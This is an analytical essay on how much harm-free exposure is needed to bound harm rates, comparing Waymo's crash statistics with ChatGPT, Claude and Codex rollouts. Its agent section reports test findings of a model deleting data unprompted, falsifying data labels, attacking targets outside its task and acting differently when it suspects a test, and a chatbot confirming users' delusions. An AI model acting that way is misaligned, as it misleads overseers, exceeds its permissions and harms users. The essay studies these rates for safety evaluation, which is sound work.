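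Between March and June, Austin reached the three expected crashes needed for a one-sided 5% test. Waymo uses two-sided 95% intervals, which require 3.7, so Austin was still just short of that standard. Picking out cities for their clean records also makes a lucky pass more likely. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers everywhere, the chance that at least one of the five cities would pass a 5% test by luck could be as high as 23%. The case for Austin is still better than its own row suggests, mainly because Waymo also had fewer serious crashes in the other cities than human drivers would have had. Phoenix had about one where human drivers would have had nine or ten, and San Francisco had about two where they would have had more than 30.

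The zeros could also change. Waymo marks a case "unknown" when it can't get the police report on the crash before publication, so a crash from the latest quarter could be added to the count later. One such crash in Austin would raise the number of expected human crashes needed for significance from 3 to 4.7, and the city would no longer pass.

Waymo's service is growing faster than this evidence. By July 2026 the public could use it in more than ten cities, while the hub covers five. In a new city with a benchmark of 0.2, Waymo would need to drive 15 million miles without a serious crash to show an improvement using that city's data alone. That would take about 14 months at Atlanta's recent pace. Results from other cities still matter in the meantime, but they support a claim about the new city only if its roads, weather and drivers are similar enough.

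### Deaths

Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes, but it will not report a comparison against it until a power analysis indicates that a statistically significant result is possible. Until then, Waymo counts fatal crashes in the "serious injury or worse" category.

That category contains about three crashes in 271.3 million miles, so at most about three can have been fatal. This limit doesn't cover freeway crashes, cases still waiting for a police report, or crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car.

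As a rough comparison, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's mileage at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If one of Waymo's serious crashes killed someone, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had one death or none about one time in five. If two did, such a fleet would have had two deaths or fewer more than two times in five.

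The time Waymo needs therefore depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal. The table assumes Waymo keeps driving 50.7 million miles a quarter, as it did in spring 2026, and has no further fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, one-sided test | Date reached | Miles needed, Waymo's two-sided interval | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | July 2026 | 338 million | October 2026 |
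| 1 | 435 million | April 2027 | 511 million | September 2027 |
| 2 | 578 million | Around the end of 2027 | 663 million | June 2028 |
| 3 | 711 million | August 2028 | 804 million | February 2029 |

These dates are approximate because the benchmark is a poor match. It comes from 2013, includes freeways and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. Many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a benchmark that counted vehicles could be higher, which would reduce the required mileage. The local rate could also be far from the national one, since serious-injury rates differ widely between Waymo's cities. Each new fatal crash would delay the date by at least eight months, even if another driver hit a stationary Waymo car.

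There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo says its cars don't speed, drink or get distracted, and it has simulated how they would have handled real fatal crashes. With 95% fewer serious crashes, the cars seem unlikely to have a higher death rate than human drivers, though three crashes are too few to show what share of the remaining ones are fatal. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have needed 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles without a death, a distance Waymo's fleet now drives in about 16 months.

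## AI release stages compared with the conversations and actions required

While Waymo's fleet needs 16 months for 275 million miles, ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, probably has that many conversations in less than seven hours.

That estimate starts from the number of users. According to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, about 200 million more than two months earlier. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of research by OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, reports about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users. If each person still sends as many messages, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day, or roughly 1 billion conversations, assuming about four messages per conversation. The true number could be higher, because CTV News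 reports that OpenAI has said people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it.

### From a test set to general release

Developers usually test a chatbot on a fixed set of prompts, then with a limited group of users, and then release it to everyone. The table shows what they could conclude from each stage if no harm occurred and every conversation carried the same risk.

| Stage | Conversations without a harm | 95% upper bound | Harms a day at that rate, with 1 billion conversations a day |
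|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| Limited trial (assumed size) | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Paying users for one day (assumed volume) | 83 million | 1 in 28 million | 36 |
| Everyone for one day (assumed volume) | 1 billion | 1 in 333 million | 3 |

The test set is about the size of those OpenAI used for mental-health risks in October 2025. The third row assumes that paying users have as many conversations per person as other users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts the number of paying users at more than 100 million.

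Going straight from the limited trial to everyone means a growth factor of 10,000 in one day. An AI developer can easily grow more slowly by changing the share of conversations that go to the new model, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy more cars. If the total doubled each day from 100,000 harm-free conversations, it would pass 1 billion after two weeks, and the bound for each day would be three harms. This protects people only if someone notices a harm within a day or so, and a user may not act on bad advice for a month.

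The first row is the hardest to interpret because developers choose test prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI warns that error rates on its test sets are not representative of ordinary use. Its tests of an update to the GPT-5 model correctly showed that the model had improved, but they were an unreliable guide to how much. On the psychosis and mania test set, the update cut the share of undesired responses from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% in challenging conversations from real use. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the reductions were 94% on the test set and about 80% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, they were 61% and 65%, although the second figure also reflects other safeguards.

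A limited trial has a different weakness in that it includes very few of the people most at risk. At the rates OpenAI estimated for weekly users, a one-week trial with 10,000 typical users would include about 15 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If no one in either group came to harm, the upper bound on the risk would still be 18% for users like the first group and 35% for users like the second.

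Some trials deliberately exclude the people who might misuse the system. Before it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers first access to the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and then to expand defensive use through its Daybreak Blue programme. This is a sensible way to limit damage. But if the developer has chosen testers it trusts, almost none of them will attempt criminal misuse, so even a million harmless sessions would provide little evidence of what criminals would do with the same access.

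### How soon the exposure arrives

After general release, products reach the required exposure quickly. The next table shows how long each one takes to accumulate 3/r units of exposure, where r is the harm rate to rule out.

Only the Waymo column uses a published volume, 50.7 million miles a quarter. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. The table assumes that each user has a conversation every other day, or 28 million conversations a day in total. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 2 million weekly users earlier in the year, according to OpenAI, and the table assumes that each gives it ten tasks a week. Both products have probably grown since.

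| Harm rate to rule out | ChatGPT (conversations) | Claude (conversations) | Codex (tasks) | Waymo (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 26 seconds | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 13 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 minutes | 2.6 hours | 1 day | 5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 43 minutes | 26 hours | 11 days | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | 7 hours | 11 days | 15 weeks | 18 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 days | 15 weeks | 3 years | 15 years |

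These times are correct only if the new model handles all of the product's use from the start. If it handles a tenth, they are ten times longer. They are also based on the assumption that someone would notice every harm, which is false for ChatGPT after 26 seconds because most of the conversations haven't finished.

The same row can describe very different amounts of harm because a mile and a conversation are not equivalent. At a rate of 1 in 100 million, Waymo's fleet would cause about one harm every six months, while ChatGPT would cause ten a day. ChatGPT would need a rate about 1,800 times lower to cause harm as rarely as Waymo, and ruling out a rate that low would take as long as it takes Waymo to rule out 1 in 100 million.

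To show with 95% confidence that a product causes a harm less than once a month on average, its developer needs three months of full-scale use without that harm occurring. This is true whether the product has a million conversations a day or a billion. The developer of a large AI product can quickly show that a harm is rare per conversation, but the product's size doesn't help when the limit is on the number of harms per month.

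### Worrying conversations and actual harm

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are among the few published rates of serious problems in real use. Besides the figures on psychosis and suicide, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the rates still hold, then in an average week 840,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.8 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.8 million show signs of heightened attachment. The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

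Many people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT would have been suicidal without it, and some may be better off for the conversation. If ChatGPT became better at helping, more people in distress might turn to it, and the rate of these conversations would go up.

To show that a worrying conversation led to harm, a researcher has to establish that the chatbot responded badly, that the person then came to harm, and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. OpenAI has partly done the first. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for it and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which responses were undesirable. The other two steps depend on events outside the chat. A developer could give the new model to a random half of users and, if it could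 find out what happened to them, compare the two groups. But that would show only whether the new model was better than the old one, not whether either was better than no chatbot.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for ways the chatbot might leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations. Another rated the rest for each kind of "disempowerment potential", from none to severe. It rated a conversation as severe for distorting reality if, for example, Claude had confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

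About 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort reality. The researchers separately looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and of actions that conflicted with the user's own values in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. They also looked for actual distortion in moderate cases, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to it.

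A small trial could easily have missed these cases, since a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have a 62% chance of containing no actual reality distortion. With 1.5 million conversations, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.045% to 0.052%, so sampling error adds little uncertainty. The main uncertainties are whether the rating model classified the cases correctly and whether users left any sign of them. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

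The study found no case in which Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgements. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of 1 in 500,000 conversations, but only for distortions that leave a visible trace in the same conversation and that the rating model can recognise. The rate of all such distortions could be higher, because people rarely say that a chatbot has changed their values.

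The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of use. An AI developer that ran its limited trial mainly with programmers would therefore measure a much lower rate than it should expect among the general public.

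Even a low rate can produce many cases when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's perception of reality, if its rate matched Claude's. By the same arithmetic, about 48,000 would show signs of actual distortion. These cases range from very serious ones to ones a user might briefly regret, so their total is not directly comparable with a count of serious-injury crashes.

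### Tasks, actions and hours for agents

An agent can do harm even if no one reads its output, and its exposure is harder to count. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 tasks without deleting anyone's data, and each task takes 200 actions and half an hour (all invented numbers). The 95% upper bound on the rate of data deletion is then 1 in 10,000 tasks, 1 in 2 million actions, or 1 in 5,000 hours.

The three bounds come from the same record, but they give different predictions once the tasks change. If customers in the next stage set tasks that take 2,000 actions and five hours, the bound per task is still 1 in 10,000, while the bounds per action and per hour both imply 1 in 1,000 for each task. If the agent also becomes twice as fast, the risk implied by the bound per hour falls to 1 in 2,000, even though the agent takes just as many actions. Counting actions is usually the safest choice when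 tasks are getting longer, but it will still understate the risk if agents make more mistakes late in a long task.

Some AI tasks are getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median is only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A trial with 30,000 turns would include only about 30 that long. If none of them caused harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm for turns of that length would be nearly 10%.

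Some actions are also more dangerous than others. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are the individual actions that agents built on its models take through software, and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that share, the invented trial's 6 million actions would include 48,000 irreversible ones, and the upper bound would be 1 in 16,000 irreversible actions. The next stage might have the agent handle customer email, where, for example, 8% of its actions are irreversible. If only irreversible actions can cause the harm, the bound for all actions would then rise tenfold, from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 200,000.

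Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, is usually harmless. An agent can also do damage with an action that looks reversible, such as displaying a patient's medical records to the wrong person. The sample consists of single actions, so it can't show harm that comes from a sequence of them, such as reading a password in one step and posting it publicly in another.

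People were also supervising much of this work. According to Anthropic, 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A clean record under these conditions is like that of a car with a safety driver, except that the supervision can weaken as a rollout continues. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't stopped watching. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67% of tool calls) than for the simplest (87%), and a mistake in a complex task may be harder to spot.

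OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a pre-release estimate of how often an agent misbehaves. OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded Astra's behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

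The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3, about 1 in 1,600, and none at level 4. The upper bounds on the rates are about 1 in 1,200 for level 3 or above and 1 in 18,000 for level 4. If the level 4 bound applied to Codex's assumed 20 million tasks a week, there could be up to about 1,100 level 4 cases a week.

The simulation results don't apply directly, for several reasons. OpenAI says they are more useful for judging risk inside the company than outside it, because customers' tasks are different. Each test covered only one turn, and a task with many turns gives the agent more chances to misbehave. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Finally, a flag in a simulation indicates what the agent might do, but nobody has been harmed.

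Smaller tests in the same document show that detecting a failure takes more runs as models improve. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were enough to detect the falsification in Sol, but would have had an 84% chance of missing it in Astra. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 6,700.

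Instructions can change the rate as much as a new model does. In simulated hacking challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet. It attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use. A release stage with careful customers who write precise instructions therefore can't set an upper limit on the rate for careless ones.

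Calculating an upper bound requires the number of tests as well as the percentage. OpenAI's table of results from simulated workplaces lists Astra's rate of destructive actions as 0.0% but omits the number of tests. The upper bound would be 3% if Astra took no destructive actions in 100 tests, and 0.03% if it took none in 10,000.

### Choosing a rate without a human benchmark

AI developers have no human rate to compare with, so the obvious benchmark is the previous model. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 flags at level 3 and Astra had 34 on the same 54,218 tasks. The difference of 39 is nearly four times the typical chance variation, so Astra almost certainly did better on these tasks.

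A model can be much safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous. Safety can also decline gradually if developers require only that each release not be much worse than the last. If the test allows a 10% increase in the harm rate, ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the rate to 2.6 times its original level.

An absolute limit would avoid this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a *risk threshold* as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. For example, a model might be allowed to add at most a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A *capability threshold* is something the model must not be able to do unless the developer adds safeguards. AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds, which are easier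 to test, but it is often unclear how much risk they allow.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million. Showing by counting alone that the risk is below the higher limit would take 30,000 plant-years without a death, and showing that it is below the lower limit would take 3 million, so engineers have to estimate such risks mainly from models of how a plant could fail.

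Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would help AI companies spend their safety budgets consistently and make it harder for them to call a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate. They also see serious objections. Estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, particularly for a general-purpose technology with both harmful and beneficial uses. Setting a threshold requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing risk, and how to handle uncertainty. Companies that must stay below a threshold also have a reason to produce low estimates.

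Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first set a threshold for acceptable risk, then work out which capabilities would exceed it, and rely mainly on tests of those capabilities when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates can also inform the decision directly, but they shouldn't determine it until they become more reliable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the risk thresholds, because the public bears the risk.

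This approach makes most sense for catastrophic harms, which may not occur even once during a rollout. For more common harms, a developer can check a risk threshold against real use. Suppose OpenAI decided that Codex should delete a customer's database no more than once a week on average. At the assumed 20 million tasks a week, the limit would be 1 deletion in 20 million tasks, and OpenAI would need 60 million tasks, or three weeks of use, without a deletion to show that Codex met it. The simulation of 54,218 tasks is about a thousandth of that size, so it could help OpenAI decide whether to begin the release but could not show that Codex met the limit.

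The threshold also has to specify the unit of exposure, or a company could meet it by choosing a favourable unit. For example, if the limit on signs of heightened emotional attachment were 1 in 1,000, OpenAI's October 2025 figures would meet it when measured per message but exceed it when measured per weekly user.

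## Harms that are missed, falsely flagged or clustered

Every bound so far is correct only if someone counted every harm. *Detection sensitivity*, s, is the share of real harms that people notice, report and attribute to the system. If a system causes harm at rate r and its developer learns of each harm with probability s, the developer will know of srn harms on average after n units of exposure. The upper bound after a stage with no known harms then follows as before:

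e^(−srn) = 0.05

r = 3/(sn)

A stage in which the developer learns of 1% of harms therefore provides as much evidence as a stage one hundredth the size in which the developer learns of every harm. The table shows the effect on a stage of 1 million conversations with no known harm.

| Detection sensitivity | Equivalent exposure | 95% upper bound | Harms in the stage at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
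| 100% | 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 | 6 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |

A sensitivity of 1% is plausible, because several steps must succeed before a harm is counted. If victims notice half of all harms and report a fifth of those, and the developer traces a tenth of the reports to its model, s is 1%.

### Crash reports

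American robotaxi companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes in which the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A company has five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle needs towing. Many less serious crashes go into a monthly report.

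The five days begin when the company learns of the crash. Robotaxis have sensors and data links, so the company usually learns of a crash soon after it happens. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never find out unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA warns that a maker with better data from its cars may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to police, though elsewhere on the same page it gives nearly 70%. For crashes with injuries, the figure is 32%. Waymo's correction for these unreported injury crashes reduces the number of harm-free miles a company needs to beat the human benchmark by about a third. The true correction may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct for unreported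 airbag or serious-injury crashes, although it thinks the human records of those are probably less complete than its own.

Reporting rules can also change during a rollout. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes a change that took effect in June 2025 and lets companies leave out some minor crashes, such as when another car hits theirs and does less than $1,000 of damage. A count of all reported crashes could therefore have fallen that summer without any change in the driving.

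Crash reports miss harms that don't involve a crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). If a patient died because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, there might be no crash to report. Crash reports have zero sensitivity to that kind of harm, so they can't be used to bound its rate, however many miles the cars drive.

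### AI incidents and the missing denominator

AI developers often have no equivalent of a crash sensor, and a user who is harmed after a conversation with an AI system may never connect the two. Public databases collect the cases that become known, mostly through news reports.

Abraham and colleagues compared one of these, the AI Incident Database, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database had at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. Many of the missing collisions were probably too minor to make the news. But the two monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.12), so multiplying the database's count by a constant would not recover the true number.

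Other harms may be even harder to find this way. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that harms which build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a distinct event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The largest block of records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, comes from a single research website. When a case becomes public, the databases usually lack the activity logs needed to establish the cause, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Mengesha and colleagues conclude that for most kinds of harm, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound on the true number.

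Even a complete count of harms would not give the harm rate without a measure of exposure. The expected number of reports is the harm rate times the exposure times the detection sensitivity, and outsiders usually know none of the three. Santoro calls the missing exposure "the denominator problem". In hiring, for example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. If reports of AI harm double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them twice as much, or victims and journalists may be reporting a larger share of the harm, and each explanation calls for a different response.

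A developer knows the exposure of its own product, so its main unknown is s. Not knowing s also makes it risky to compare stages. If reports per conversation fall by half after an update, the model may be safer, or its new users may be less likely to complain.

### What reporting criteria leave out

Laws in the European Union and California now require AI developers to report some serious incidents, but a harm that doesn't meet the legal criteria may go unreported. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases needed an international response, two needed a lower-level alert, and three needed neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

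The laws have larger gaps, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer might see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn whether that person used it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", because the developer sees the dangerous event while other people see the harm. They also point out that developers have the least incentive to report.

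Judging each incident separately can hide a large total. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, but any one image might rate as a moderate harm. High thresholds can also hide widespread harm. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below it.

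The psychological effects of chatbots are even harder to fit into an incident report, because they have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses and raise an alarm when the losses exceed a set limit. Reviewers would then not need to identify a single event. But a rise in reports shows a rise in harm only if the share of harms detected stays the same, and if the usual level of harm is already too high, a steady rate would raise no alarm. The ten cases show how criteria can fail, but they can't show how often, because there are too few of them and they were chosen to be varied.

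### Estimating detection sensitivity

A developer can test its monitoring with planted cases, such as invented conversations in which the chatbot does something harmful. If the monitoring catches all 30 planted cases, the share it misses is below about 10% by the rule of three. Showing that it misses less than 1% requires it to catch all of 299 cases.

Real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe a user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not flag the messages.

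An audit of 20,000 real conversations avoids this problem. Several of the paper's authors work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI. A separate AI model, the judge, flagged 800 conversations for possible suicide risk or self-harm. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of these, so both safeguards failed in three cases.

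The clinicians could not find cases this way if the judge had missed them too, so they also reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing which ones the judge had flagged. Six involved suicide risk or self-harm, and the judge had flagged all six. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues divide the three known failures by 54% to get an upper estimate of about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. This ignores chance variation in the count of three. Dividing the upper bound for three events, 7.75, by 54% gives about 14 failures.

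They also found no failures among the 600 conversations, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. But only six of those conversations (1%) involved suicide risk or self-harm. For users at risk, no failures in six cases is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

Another method compares two sources of reports. Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues (2012), in *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, used it to estimate road deaths in Lilongwe, Malawi. Over one year a hospital recorded 97 deaths and the police recorded 143, with 36 people on both lists. The hospital had therefore recorded 36 of the 143 deaths known to the police, or 25%. If it had also recorded 25% of all road deaths, the total was

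N = (97 × 143)/36 ≈ 385

Samuel and colleagues use a slightly different formula and estimate 380 deaths, with a 95% interval of 298 to 463. The two lists together contain 204 people, so nearly half of the deaths were probably on neither list.

An AI developer could do the same with user complaints and the cases its classifier finds. The method requires the two sources to be independent. If both tend to pick up the most obvious harms, they will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. Errors in matching cases between the sources also distort the estimate. In Lilongwe, the estimate more than doubled when the researchers required ages to match, because the hospital often didn't know the ages of people who were dead on arrival.

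When nobody can estimate s, the developer can still show how the bound depends on it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach, with bounds that widen as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows. The developer can also calculate how high s would have to be for a claim to hold. After 10 million conversations with no known harm, a developer can claim a rate below 1 in 1 million only if s is at least 30%. After 1 billion, 0.3% is enough, but no number of conversations is enough if the developer cannot detect the harm at all.

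### False alarms

A classifier that reads every conversation can raise s, but it will also flag harmless conversations. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 1 million conversations, and the classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. At 1 billion conversations a day, it would produce about 900 correct flags and about a million false ones each day. If each flag took five minutes to check, checking them all would require more than 10,000 full-time reviewers.

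For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 1 million. Showing that it is this low would take over 3 million harmless conversations without a false flag. False positives are a problem even for more common events. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure harmful content on Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are of such content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

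A developer that only wants to know the rate doesn't have to check every flag. Let p be the share of conversations flagged, r the true harm rate, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Then

p = sr + f(1 − r)

r = (p − f)/(s − f)

Statisticians call the second line the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, the classifier flags about 1,000.9 conversations per million, and the formula correctly gives one harm per million. But the answer depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the developer estimates f as 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives 12 harms per million, and if the developer estimates 0.101%, the result is negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses an AI model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses, warns that even at a prevalence near 1 in 1,000, the corrected count is meaningless unless false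 positives are extremely rare.

The correction is more useful for common categories. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applies a related method to 2,977 British police logs. After people reviewed 250 passages, the estimated share of logs in the "uncertain" category fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. Data that contain no real cases also help. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) measures how often a detector wrongly labels papers as AI-written by running it on papers from 2020 to 2022, which the study treats as free of AI writing. A chatbot developer will rarely have a large set of real conversations known to be harmless.

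For rare harms, human review of a stratified sample usually works better. The developer groups conversations by classifier score, and reviewers read a larger share of the suspicious groups. The table shows an invented example with 10 million conversations.

| Classifier score | Conversations | Reviewed | Harms found | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Middle | 490,000 | 4,900 | 2 | 200 |
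| Low | 9.5 million | 9,500 | 0 | 0 |

Each conversation reviewed represents 10 conversations in the high group, 100 in the middle group and 1,000 in the low group. Weighting the 22 harms found in this way gives an estimated total of 400. At that rate, a simple random sample of the same size, 15,400 conversations, would contain 0.6 harms on average.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. Finding no harms in 9,500 of its conversations is compatible with up to 3,000 harms in the whole group, more than seven times the estimated total. Skipping that group would mean assuming that the classifier never gives a harmful conversation a low score.

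Pinterest samples its content daily in a similar way. An AI model labels the sample and people check some of its labels. Dobi and colleagues report that favouring risky items raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. They also found that user reports correlate only weakly with the measured rate, so a developer can't safely use complaints as a substitute. In their simulation, favouring risky items too strongly made the interval 2.9 times wider than moderate weighting did, because a few less risky items then had to represent a very large number of others.

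### Reporting delays

Even a harm that someone eventually reports is missing from the count until the report arrives. Meanwhile, the same fault can go on hurting people. If it causes h harms a day at first and use doubles every D days, the number of harms over a delay of L days is

h × D × (2^(L/D) − 1)/ln 2

The table starts from one harm a day.

| Delay | Use stays constant | Use doubles every 60 days | Use doubles every 30 days |
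|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 days | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| 170 days | 170 | 530 | 2,200 |

NHTSA requires companies to report serious crashes within five days of learning about them. Some of these reports used to be due within one day, but the agency relaxed the rule partly because its own staff often didn't follow up for several days. In Abraham and colleagues' data, the average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days. A few very late reports can raise an average a lot, and the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was only one day. An AI developer that doubles use every day has much less time to act, because a fault that starts at one harm a day would cause about 183 harms during a one-week delay.

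Delays also weaken the evidence from a clean record, because recent use has not had time to produce reports. If use has always doubled every 30 days and every harm takes 30 days to reach the developer, half of all use so far is too recent for any harm from it to have been reported. With a delay of 170 days, that share rises to 98%.

Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by *nowcasting*, or estimating how many cases have occurred but not yet been reported. If 40% of reports usually arrive within a month and the developer has 20 for the latest month, it should expect about 50 eventually. With no reports, this method gives an estimate of zero, so the developer can instead use the bound 3/(sn) with s set to 0.4, or lower if some harms are never reported to it.

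### Clustered harms

Harms often come in groups because many conversations share a user, a fault or a software version. A million conversations may then contain much less information than a million independent ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

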